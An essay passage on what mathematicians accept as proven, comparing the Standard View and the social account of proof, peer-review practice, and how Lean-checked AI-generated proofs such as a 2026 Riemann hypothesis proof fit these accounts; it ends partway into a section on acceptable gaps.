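# What mathematical communities accept as proven, and what that implies for trusting AI proofs

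## Proofs, formal proofs and AI-generated proofs

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from assumptions already granted, and a theorem is a statement that has such a proof. Truth, proof, publication and acceptance are four separate conditions. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was already true when Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, but nobody proved it until November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, then released a proof as computer code instead of publishing a paper, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Papers can also appear without proving anything. OpenAI, another AI company, released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and three have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof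 is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Making a proof public also doesn't mean that mathematicians will accept it. A 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, offering a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, went online the same day as Alpöge's, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians also sometimes accept a proof that is wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 argument that four colours suffice for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

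An accepted theorem is a statement that mathematicians in the field treat as proved and use in their own work. Most of the mathematicians who use it have never checked its proof.

### One small theorem, proved twice

Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even. A textbook might prove it like this:

> Each of the two numbers is twice some whole number, so we can write them as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number.

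This is an informal proof, meaning a proof in ordinary mathematical prose that leaves routine steps to the reader. Here the reader has to supply only the rule for taking a common factor outside a bracket and the fact that m + n is a whole number. In a research paper the omitted steps can be far longer, and sometimes only a specialist can fill them in.

Informal proofs work because anyone who doubts a step can ask for more detail. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) attribute the unusual degree of consensus in mathematics to the fact that an author can, in principle, spell out any argument until each step is a plain application of the standard axioms and rules of inference. Their example is Edward Nelson, who announced in 2011 that the usual axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. The claim was far from what other mathematicians believed,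 but the dispute ended quickly because critics pointed to a subtle flaw in his argument and Nelson acknowledged it. Klowden and Tao add that, in practice, authors rarely spell out their arguments this fully, and both minor and major mistakes are common in the literature.

A formal proof does go down to that level. Every step in it follows a fixed rule of logic from stated axioms, so that a program can check it. Here is the same theorem in Lean, the language that mathematicians most often use for the purpose, adapted from the official Lean textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*:

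```lean
def IsEven (x : Nat) := ∃ k, x = 2 * k

theorem sum_of_evens (x y : Nat) (hx : IsEven x) (hy : IsEven y) :
    IsEven (x + y) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hy
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The line that begins with `def` defines a natural number x as even if there exists (∃) a number k with x = 2 × k.

The statement begins with the word `theorem`, followed by a name, two natural numbers x and y, and two assumptions (`hx`, that x is even, and `hy`, that y is even). The conclusion, that x + y is even, is on the next line. The proof comes after `:= by`.

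The two `obtain` lines split the assumptions into parts and name them. The assumption that x is even gives a number `m` and the fact `hm` that x = 2 × m. The assumption that y is even gives `n` in the same way. These are the m and n of the prose version.

The definition of "even" requires a number and a proof that x + y is twice that number. The last line gives both. The number is `m + n`, and the proof is the part beginning `by rw`, where `rw` is short for "rewrite". The proof replaces x by 2 × m and y by 2 × n, then multiplies out the bracket in 2 × (m + n) with a rule named `Nat.mul_add`, a step the prose version left to the reader. Both sides of the equation are then identical, which completes the proof.

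The example also shows that formal checking does not establish whether the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the code, matches what its author meant. If the 2 in the first line is changed to a 3, the rest of the code still works, and Lean accepts a theorem named `sum_of_evens` that is about multiples of three. The Lean reference manual therefore tells users to treat whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means as separate questions.

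### Proof assistants, kernels and Mathlib

Lean is one of many proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs. Others include Isabelle, Rocq, HOL Light and Mizar. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, dates Lean to 2013, when Leo de Moura introduced it at Microsoft. Its logic is a form of type theory, whereas most mathematicians learned to treat set theory as the foundation of their subject. To reassure them, Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that arguments in either system can be translated into the other, provided the set theorist adds some axioms about very large infinite sets. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* points out to newcomers that Lean is not an AI system. People can write Lean code by hand or with AI, and Lean checks it the same way.

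A kernel does that checking. It is the small part of a proof assistant that verifies each step, and the soundness of everything else depends on it. The `rw` command in the example above is a tactic, a program that works out detailed steps so that the author does not have to type them. Tactics are complicated and, like other complicated programs, have bugs. But according to the Lean reference manual, each tactic has to produce a fully explicit proof for the kernel, which does nothing except check such proofs. A bug in a tactic can therefore waste an author's time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted. The underlying logic is also simple enough for other programmers to write their own kernels and check the same proof with them.

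Most people who write formal proofs in Lean start from Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, rather than from the axioms. Mathlib grew out of work by Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl in 2017. According to Hales's figures from October 2026, it holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, written by more than 700 contributors. Someone who needs a standard inequality can cite it from the library. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) reports that the library covers most of an undergraduate degree, a good part of graduate school and selected research topics. Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* says that experts in the relevant mathematics and experts in Lean both review contributions, to make sure that definitions and statements mean what a mathematician would expect. The kernel cannot check this, as the example of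 the multiples of three showed.

### Two forms of AI-generated proof

AI systems deliver mathematics either as prose or as code for a proof assistant to check.

A language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes proofs in prose, like any other informal proof, so someone has to read them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, asked ChatGPT in October 2025 whether an optimisation method of Yurii Nesterov's always converges to a minimum, a question open since 1983. ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the sound parts and fed them back. He had a proof of a simplified case after about twelve hours over three days, and the full result a few days later. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues had an easier time with a system built on Gemini, whose proof of a special case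 in algebraic geometry they could follow line by line. In both examples, mathematicians who knew the field checked the arguments one at a time.

That arrangement becomes harder to sustain as the output grows. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a statement of scope, but no scientific ideas, for work on optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs that the researchers expected to need months to review. OpenAI's 722 papers present the same problem on a larger scale, and about 45% of them came with at least some Lean code.

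When a proof is written as code, the proof assistant's kernel checks each step in place of a human reader. The code may come from autoformalisation, in which an AI system reads a paper and translates its informal mathematics into a proof assistant's language. Taylor reserves the term "semi-autoformalisation" for cases where a person guides the definitions and statements and the AI system does the rest. An AI system can also develop a new proof in Lean, so there may never be a readable paper to translate.

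Before AI systems could formalise proofs, the work was slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and was about 500,000 lines long. As late as March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that formalising a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it, too long for routine use. That estimate was soon out of date. The dates below come from Hales and, for the last two entries, from Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

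| Date | What an AI system formalised | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Prime number theorem (Math Inc.) | People stepped in whenever the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | Large parts of Munkres's topology textbook (Josef Urban) | 130,000 lines in two weeks |
| March 2026 | Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (Math Inc.) | About 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000 |
| May 2026 | Large parts of 26 textbooks (Meta) | |
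| 4 September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 13 million lines in 11 days |
| 8 September 2026 | A new theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI) | Released together with the theorem |
| 27 October 2026 | Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom) | More than 250,000 lines behind the statement alone |
| 4 November 2026 | The Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry (Axiom) | About 16 million lines |

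The change also affected individual mathematicians. Taylor, who describes himself as probably the worst student in the Lean course he took in 2025, had two of his joint papers in Lean within a month of first trying in February 2026. The code was extremely poor then but has improved a great deal since. More than a dozen colleagues in his field have now done the same, and one of them, who had never used Lean before March, has produced several million lines.

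The Fermat proof alone has about five times as many lines as Mathlib, the library it builds on. The Lean developer Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files in the proof and 8,312 in Mathlib. People have reviewed Mathlib's files, but nobody reviews 13 million lines of code that way.

### What AI systems had proved by December 2026

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students whose problems have known answers. In February 2026 models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in the First Proof challenge within a week. That August an unreleased version of Claude, prompted by an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training, proved that more than 66% of the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis lie on the line where the hypothesis says they all lie. The best earlier figure was about 42%. On 8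 September OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents, working for 88 hours, had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. OpenAI's 722 papers followed in October. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, and on the same day Alpöge, working with Claude, released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

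That last proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres's summary, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the day of the release, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) cautioned that a claimed proof is not yet an accepted one. About a day later, on 21 November, after several independent programs had checked the code, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

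Nobody had read the whole proof by then. But a number theorist who cites a fifty-year-old theorem has usually not read its proof either, and colleagues do not object. What reasons do mathematicians have for believing a theorem whose proof they have not checked, and do those reasons still apply when an AI system wrote the proof?

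## Two accounts of what makes a theorem accepted

A number theorist who cites a fifty-year-old theorem without having read its proof can defend doing so in two ways. She can say that the published proof shows that a complete formal proof exists, even if nobody ever writes it out. Or she can say that for fifty years other people have read the proof, found new ones and built on the theorem, and have found nothing wrong. Philosophers call the first defence the Standard View. The second is the social account, and three computer scientists gave its best-known statement in 1979. The two accounts lead to the same verdict on most old theorems, but to different verdicts when a computer has checked a proof that nobody has read.

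### The Standard View

Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes a short version from the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who wrote in 1986 that a proof is rigorous when it "is (or could be) written out" as a chain of inferences from the axioms of set theory, each made by a stated rule. The words "or could be" matter most, because hardly anyone writes proofs out this way.

Defenders of the view disagree about how close the prose has to come to the formal proof. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), who oppose the view, describe its versions in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. For Hamami, a proof is rigorous if and only if a mathematician could routinely translate it into a formal one. Jody Azzouni requires only that the prose convince other mathematicians that a formal proof exists, even if it doesn't contain that proof. He thinks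 this explains why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct. For Jeremy Avigad, to judge a proof correct is in effect to judge that a formal proof exists, whether or not the reader thinks of it in those terms.

Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, also raises a serious problem for his own side. Formal proofs are complex and fragile, and one wrong step means there is no proof. Suppose a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step. The chance of judging every step correctly is then 37% for a proof of 100 steps, 13% for 200 steps and under 2% for 400, and formal proofs often run to thousands. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could tell from a few pages of prose that such a proof exists. Avigad answers that mathematicians work in ways that still let them meet the formal standard reliably. The calculation also treats every misjudgement as independent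 and final, whereas a reader who knows the subject often notices that a conclusion looks wrong and goes back.

Critics object that the translation may need new ideas. People who write out formal proofs have to fill gaps and correct errors, which they would not have to do if the formal proof were already implicit in the prose. Avigad accepts this and told Weatherall and Wolfson that he would prefer a weaker word than "translated". In an argument that appears in Weatherall and Wolfson's 2024 draft of their paper, Brendan Larvor says that the Standard View is trivial if an informal proof is only a string of symbols with some left out, but that if the informal proof has a meaning the symbols lack, the formal proof omits part of what convinced the reader.

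The large formalisations of 2026 are strong evidence that correct published proofs have formal counterparts, and Weatherall and Wolfson concede that they generally do. The formalisations are weaker evidence that translating a published proof into a formal one is routine, because an AI system that fills a gap in the proof may have supplied the missing idea itself.

Readers also don't check proofs by translating them into formal ones. Michael Detlefsen observed that mathematicians seldom formalise a proof, before or after publication, and seldom write one so that its formal version is obvious. A defender of the Standard View can reply that it describes what makes a judgement about a proof right, however the reader reached that judgement.

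Weatherall and Wolfson think this reply concedes too much. Logicians designed formal systems to capture the arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so it is no surprise that good proofs can be formalised. But that can't be why mathematicians were entitled to believe them. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes convinced readers for two thousand years before there was a formal system to translate it into. The objection doesn't refute the Standard View as an account of what a correct proof is, but it does show that the view doesn't explain by itself where confidence in a proof comes from.

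### The social account

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, were writing about software. Some of their colleagues wanted to prove by formal logic that a program meets its specification, and they recommended this as a way to make programming more like mathematics. De Millo and colleagues answered that mathematics doesn't work like that. Their argument runs:

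1. The proofs that mathematicians publish are not formal derivations.
2. Mathematicians become confident in a theorem because other people read its proof, restate it, generalise it and use it.
3. Nobody does any of this with a machine verification.
4. So a machine verification should not earn the confidence that a theorem earns.

As evidence that published proofs are not formal, they pointed to *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead filled three volumes without getting past elementary arithmetic. They also cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages, even assuming set theory and elementary analysis. W. D. Maurer replied in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, the letters the same journal printed that November. He wrote that nobody has to start from first principles, and that an author who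 may cite known theorems ends up with a formal proof perhaps ten or a hundred times as long as the informal one. He reckoned that a computer could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia* in under two hours.

Maurer was right about the practicalities. By 2009, the prime number theorem, the four colour theorem and the Jordan curve theorem had formal proofs of 30,000 to 75,000 lines each (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, *Social processes, program verification and all that*, 2009). These proofs contradict the suggestion that formal proofs of serious theorems are out of reach, though most journal articles are still informal, as the 1979 paper said.

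The account of how confidence grows has held up better. A mathematician tells colleagues about a new proof, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Readers who believe the proof restate it in their own terms, which produces new versions and sometimes new proofs. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 more than fifty were known. Paul Cohen's method of forcing, introduced in set theory in the 1960s, baffled most of its first readers. It gained trust as others recast it in algebraic terms, generalised it and found the generalisations useful.

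De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's mistake. A third group then produced a proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof by itself does little to raise confidence. But the example also counts against the social process, which had produced a two-to-one majority without locating the mistake that a formal version of each proof would have exposed.

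Leslie Lamport, another of the November correspondents, objected that the correctness of a theorem is not "to be decided by a general election". The 1979 paper is about confidence in theorems, not their truth, so the objection does not apply to it. The paper even says that mathematicians who regard a theorem as established take it to be one that "could be demonstrated by formal, deductive logic", which is close to the Standard View. The remaining disagreement is about what entitles anyone to believe that such a demonstration exists.

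To show why verifications get no such treatment, De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to a verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody will read those lines, sketch them on a napkin or borrow a trick from them, so people can only believe the verification blindly or not at all. Maurer answered that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet programmers trust the compiler. Drawing on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, Asperti and colleagues distinguish between a proof's role in certifying that a theorem is true and its role in explaining why, and add that a computer can take over the certifying while people look for the explanation.

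Maurer's comparison with compilers shows that blind faith and disbelief are not the only options. Nobody inspects a compiler's output, but many people use the compiler and complain when it goes wrong. Similarly, people read a proof assistant's kernel, try to break it and write rival versions. The social process still takes place, but it applies to the checker instead of the individual proof.

So the conclusion follows only if nothing but reading and reusing the proof can produce confidence. In their published response, De Millo and colleagues said there was no objective evidence that verification was even as effective as ordinary testing, only testimonials from the people who did it. That was a fair complaint in 1979. But they had also predicted that a verifier given a real program would never return "VERIFIED", and by 2009 Asperti and colleagues could point to verified compilers and verified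 parts of operating systems. Commenting later on his own *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport said that De Millo and colleagues' paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification, which seems about right.

One of those observations is that people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other informally. Maurer agreed, and wrote that a proof of correctness has a formal step and an informal one, neither valid without the other.

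### The same argument against AI proofs

In November 2026, two of the three authors returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a response to OpenAI's October release of papers, 162 of them machine-verified. Their arguments concern specification, regress and utility.

The old point about requirements also applies to specification in mathematics. If the formal statement contains a subtle mistake, a flawless proof will prove the wrong theorem. Their example is Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. Euler had no precise definition of such a solid. V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside, and mathematicians needed another century to settle which solids the formula covers.

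The example shows that a statement can be unclear even after people have accepted a proof of it. But Euler's proof was informal, and nobody could have entered it in a proof assistant without first defining a polyhedron. The objection is also more serious for some theorems than for others. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it needs only whole numbers and powers. The objection is serious for the classification of finite simple groups, which takes a vast amount of code just to state. DeMillo and Lipton overreach when they add that formal provers will always report failure for truly interesting theorems, since Lean had accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem two months earlier.

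They use "regress" to mean the question of who checks the checker. They say anyone who accepts a Lean-checked proof has to trust the AI model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that inspecting a program's code cannot show that it is trustworthy, because the tools that compile and run it must be trusted too. They also cite the bugs that people and AI agents found in Lean during 2026.

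They are right that machine checking still requires trust, though in different things. But their list of things to trust is too long. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks the finished code however it was produced. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers, but this would count against the kernel only if it had accepted the mistaken theorems, and they don't show that it had. Their argument also applies to human referees, who have no checker behind them either. The 1979 answer was that mathematics manages without certainty. If it does, then kernels and referees are both fallible, and what matters is which lets through more errors.

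One part of the regress argument applies specifically to formal proofs. In a formal system, anything follows from a single false statement, and thousands of proofs may depend on one library. DeMillo and Lipton worry that a small undetected defect could spread through everything built on it. How likely that is depends on how well people test the shared parts, which is an empirical question.

In their third point, they grant that the statement is right and the software perfect, and ask, "So what?" They say that an unreadable proof carries only one bit of information, verified or not verified, and that its utility is effectively zero if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. Weatherall and Wolfson make a more careful case for part of this. They argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to give mathematicians what they want from it, and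 that some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable. Decades earlier, the topologist William Thurston had argued that understanding is central to mathematics.

All this can be true without giving anyone a reason to doubt the theorem. It also assumes that a theorem is useful only through its proof. The 1979 paper denied this, because mathematicians use a theorem as a step in larger proofs and engineers put numbers into it. Many results in number theory begin "if the Riemann hypothesis holds", and a proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition. DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody systematically removes such conditions from the literature, and that the conditional results are valid without a proof of the hypothesis. They are valid, but a proof would also establish their conclusions for anyone who needs them.

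They end more mildly than they begin. They don't want to outlaw Lean-checked proofs, and they count Lean verification among several "different grounds for rational inference", which it was not in 1979. As a test, they propose that an AI company pick one theorem and send a person to present it and take questions at the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts for contributed talks. The talk would show whether anybody can explain the proof, but it would reveal much less about whether a proof millions of lines long contains a mistake.

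### Objective or "culturally robust"

Andrew Granville approaches the social account as a number theorist. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) asks whether an accepted proof is objectively true or "culturally robust". By robust he means, roughly, that experts know the proof's methods and trust its plan, so they expect to be able to repair any mistake that turns up. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, he says mathematicians hope a proof is correct because many people have looked at it from different perspectives.

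He knows from experience how this can go wrong. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced that the gaps between neighbouring primes are, infinitely often, smaller than any fixed fraction of the average gap. They wrote out the new part of the argument in detail but only sketched some technical lemmas. The lemmas looked like known ones, so experts believed them, and prominent mathematicians praised the result to the press. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan then extended the method and found that it gave infinitely many gaps of 16 or less, which is almost the twin prime conjecture. That seemed too good to be true, so they traced their steps back to one of the sketched lemmas and found a counterexample to it.

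Goldston and Yildirim's plan turned out to be sound, and they repaired the proof with János Pintz. Later work that built on theirs showed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also had a gap, which he and Richard Taylor closed while keeping to his overall plan. Daniel Biss published a result in homotopy theory in the *Annals of Mathematics* in the early 2000s, but a mistake in one proposition invalidated his main theorem.

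These cases support Granville's account of how mathematicians come to accept proofs. Experts decide by habit and reputation which details to check, and this culture determined when people stopped checking the lemma. But it did not affect whether the lemma was true, because the counterexample that ended the first dispute would have been a counterexample in any mathematical culture.

In the same 2023 interview, Granville doubted that Lean is more secure than most human work, since the result is only as good as the people who convert the proof into Lean. He is wrong about the steps of a proof, because the kernel checks them no matter who typed them, but he has a point about definitions and statements.

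The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli takes a middle position that fits these cases well. Granville quotes her definition of a proof as a correct deductive argument from accepted premises that is "shareable and verifiable a priori". The community therefore doesn't decide whether an argument is correct, but De Toffoli ties the criteria for accepting it as rigorous to a particular community at a particular time. She calls arguments that meet those criteria "simil-proofs". As Weatherall and Wolfson explain the term, a simil-proof is an apparent proof without obvious errors that may later turn out to be fallacious, but it can still justify belief. This is fallibilism, the view that a person can be justified in believing something and still be mistaken. For the eleven years before Heawood found Kempe's mistake, mathematicians had no proof of the four colour theorem, but on De Toffoli's account they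 could still have been justified in believing it.

### A correct proof that nobody has read

Levent Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean illustrate the difference between the accounts. On the Standard View, if the code is correct and its statement is the right one, the Riemann hypothesis had a proof as soon as the code existed. A mathematician may accept the theorem once she has good evidence that a formal proof exists, and a successful kernel check is about the most direct evidence she can have. Reading the proof would help her understand it but would not make the theorem any more proved.

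On the social account, a proof written in code that nobody has read deserves almost no confidence at first. DeMillo and Lipton say of an unreadable machine proof that "it fails to function as a proof at all". Confidence should grow slowly, as people extract the ideas, find a second proof and use the methods elsewhere.

The events of November 2026 fit the Standard View better. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence after about a day, though nobody had read all of the code. But those communities know and trust the software, so number theorists at large are a better test. The social account in its 1979 form is wrong about how mathematicians behave if number theorists drop the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" from their papers before anyone can explain the proof. If they wait for a readable proof, the account is right about their behavior, though the Standard View could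 still be right that they didn't need to wait.

The accounts also differ on how much a theorem's later use adds to confidence in it. On the social account, every successful application should raise confidence noticeably, while on the Standard View, applications add little once a sound kernel has checked the proof, except as a guard against a software bug or a misstated theorem.

De Toffoli's definition requires an argument that mathematicians can share and verify a priori, that is, by reasoning alone. Alpöge's code is public, and anyone with enough computing power can run a checker on it. Whether this meets her definition depends on whether running a program counts as a priori verification or a person has to follow the argument.

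## What refereeing checks and which errors it misses

On the social account, confidence in a theorem comes from the people who read its proof. For many papers, the referee is the only reader whose job is to judge whether the proof is correct. Refereeing is the mathematicians' word for peer review. A journal editor sends a submitted paper to an expert, who advises whether the result is new, correct and interesting enough to publish. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, the referee should be "reasonably convinced" of the paper's accuracy. This requires much less than checking every line, and a referee can honestly recommend a paper after skipping large parts of it.

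### What editors ask for and what referees do

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, 87 with journal editors and 8 with publishers' staff. The interviewees also gave Greiffenhagen 100 technical reports, 120 shorter opinions and 50 emails. They talked mostly about highly ranked journals, so his account probably makes refereeing look better than it is on average.

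The most prestigious journals referee papers in two stages. An editor first asks several people, often senior ones, for a "quick opinion" on whether the result matters. If the opinions are good, the editor asks someone else, often younger, to check the proofs. Editors usually use only one such referee because they think a second report would waste scarce effort. The job takes eight to ten hours on average, though some interviewees had spent 50 hours on a paper and one remembered spending six weeks on nothing else. All the interviewees held the author primarily responsible for correctness. One said the author was 100% responsible and the referee 85%.

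Editors don't agree on how much checking to expect. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and got 13 replies. Six editors thought a referee should check all proofs in detail, though one of them added that, to be reasonable, he or she was happy with a referee who checked some. Five thought checking some proofs was enough. Estimates of the hours a referee should spend on correctness ran from 5 to 80. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees check correctness well, with 61% at top journals and 42.5% at middling ones. Thirteen replies are too few to establish the true figure, but these estimates come from people who read the referees' reports.

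Referees seldom read a paper from start to finish. According to Greiffenhagen, they look for the structure of the argument and then for the step on which the rest depends. An expert who has tried the problem often knows where that step must be, and one interviewee would open a 70-page paper at page 37 because "this is where the action has to be". Steps that use a familiar technique for a familiar purpose get much less attention. Another interviewee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part.

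Referees read more carefully when something looks wrong, such as a theorem stronger than its methods should allow, a small lemma that doesn't fit with what they know about the area, or writing that suddenly becomes vaguer. Most mathematics journals also tell referees who wrote the paper. Referees read well-known authors less closely, though only in the areas where those authors made their reputation, and they read newcomers more closely. Editors defended this as a way to save effort, and one said the process would break down if every paper got the scrutiny that a new PhD's paper gets. All these shortcuts depend on knowing how human authors tend to go wrong, which is one reason to ask separately whether they work on AI-written prose.

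Referees rarely find a fatal mistake in a paper. They send back long lists of typos, and the next most usual problem is a step they can't follow. The author then explains the step, or tries to and discovers that the explanation fails. For example, Andrew Wiles answered Nick Katz's questions about the 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem one after another until he reached one he couldn't answer. Katz had attended Wiles's lectures on the same material without noticing the problem.

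Sometimes the exchange never reaches a conclusion. One interviewee and a colleague had worked for weeks on a paper they didn't believe but couldn't fault. An editor who got no replies to requests for opinions on another paper learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but had not yet found a mistake. Papers can also be published after refereeing has failed. *Various and Sundry*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, concludes that this happened with Shinichi Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture.

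Referees who read this way are good at catching theorems that are false or too strong, because they compare the claim with what else is known in the area, but they tend to miss mistakes in steps that look routine. Greiffenhagen's evidence can't show how many such mistakes get through, because the interviews cover only what editors believe referees do, and the reports contain only what referees chose to write down.

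Another way to measure refereeing is to see how often two referees of the same paper agree. Geist and colleagues had to use conferences for this, since journals seldom ask for two reports. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The one mathematics conference scored 0.78, and seven in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences averaged 0.13.

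Löwe, one of the three, has since argued in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* (2022) that kappa can't show that mathematicians simply see whether a proof is right, because a referee's recommendation reflects both taste and a judgement of correctness. Two referees can have a low kappa even if each would catch every fatal flaw, since they may disagree about whether a correct paper is good enough for the journal. They may also agree on a flawed paper because they have the same taste and both missed the flaw.

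### How mathematicians judge the proofs they read

Once a paper is in print, most readers take its correctness for granted. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos) reports a survey of 118 research mathematicians, in which 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof correct because a journal had published it, and 12% disagreed. For proofs in respected journals by an author they trusted, 83% agreed. But one of the nine mathematicians interviewed at a leading department for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) said she couldn't bring herself to use a theorem until she had followed its proof, even if someone she respected immensely believed it.

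Referees are more divided about relying on an author's name. Among 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% agreed that they were often very confident in a manuscript's proof because of who wrote it, and 41% disagreed.

These habits can form a circle. The reader trusts the journal, the journal trusts its referee and the referee trusts the author. The author may in turn be waiting for the journal. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had heard junior mathematicians say they were nervous about using their own result until a journal had accepted it. Each has some reason to rely on the next, but all of them may be assuming that someone else checked the same lemma. A journal normally supplies one expert, and more would help only if they checked the proof differently. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that experts with different backgrounds do, and that this is why many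 mathematicians want several experts to vouch for a result before they build on it.

In experiments, the author's name had a limited effect on how mathematicians judged arguments. Weber and colleagues describe a study in which 190 mathematicians rated an argument's persuasiveness from 0 to 100. The half who were told it came from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood, a famous analyst, rated it more than 17 points higher on average. A second study replicated the result. But Littlewood's argument fell short of a proof. When the mathematicians rated actual proofs, the name made no difference, perhaps because those proofs were short enough to check.

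An author's name seems to matter more when a step is puzzling. Six of eight mathematicians in another interview study said the author would affect how they read a proof. One said that an odd step in a colleague's proof deserved hard work to justify it, while an odd step in a student's proof deserved less. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or an undergraduate had written them. Working harder to justify a colleague's odd step is a sensible use of time, since that step is more likely to be right. But it also means that readers give a good mathematician's mistake the benefit of the doubt even after noticing something odd.

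Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid even when it is short and they have plenty of time to check it. Annie and John Selden, two mathematicians who study education, had judged one elementary number theory argument clearly valid and another clearly invalid because of a gap. When later researchers showed both arguments to 20 mathematicians, 14 accepted the first and only 12 rejected the second.

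In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof from undergraduate calculus, that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant, was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians accepted the proof more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident in their verdict than those who accepted it. When the researchers gave those who had accepted the proof a reason others had offered for rejecting it, most didn't change their minds.

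That last result suggests that the two camps disagreed about how much a proof may leave out, because someone who had merely missed a mistake would have conceded it. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) limits how far this generalizes. In that study, 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. They split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but agreed strongly that the proofs using standard methods were valid. Those who split also knew that colleagues might judge differently. So mathematicians do share a standard for ordinary proofs, but in borderline cases they have to decide whether an omission matters.

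### Acceptable gaps and errors

An acceptable gap is an omitted step that experts judge they could fill in. An error is a step that is false or doesn't follow from what came before.

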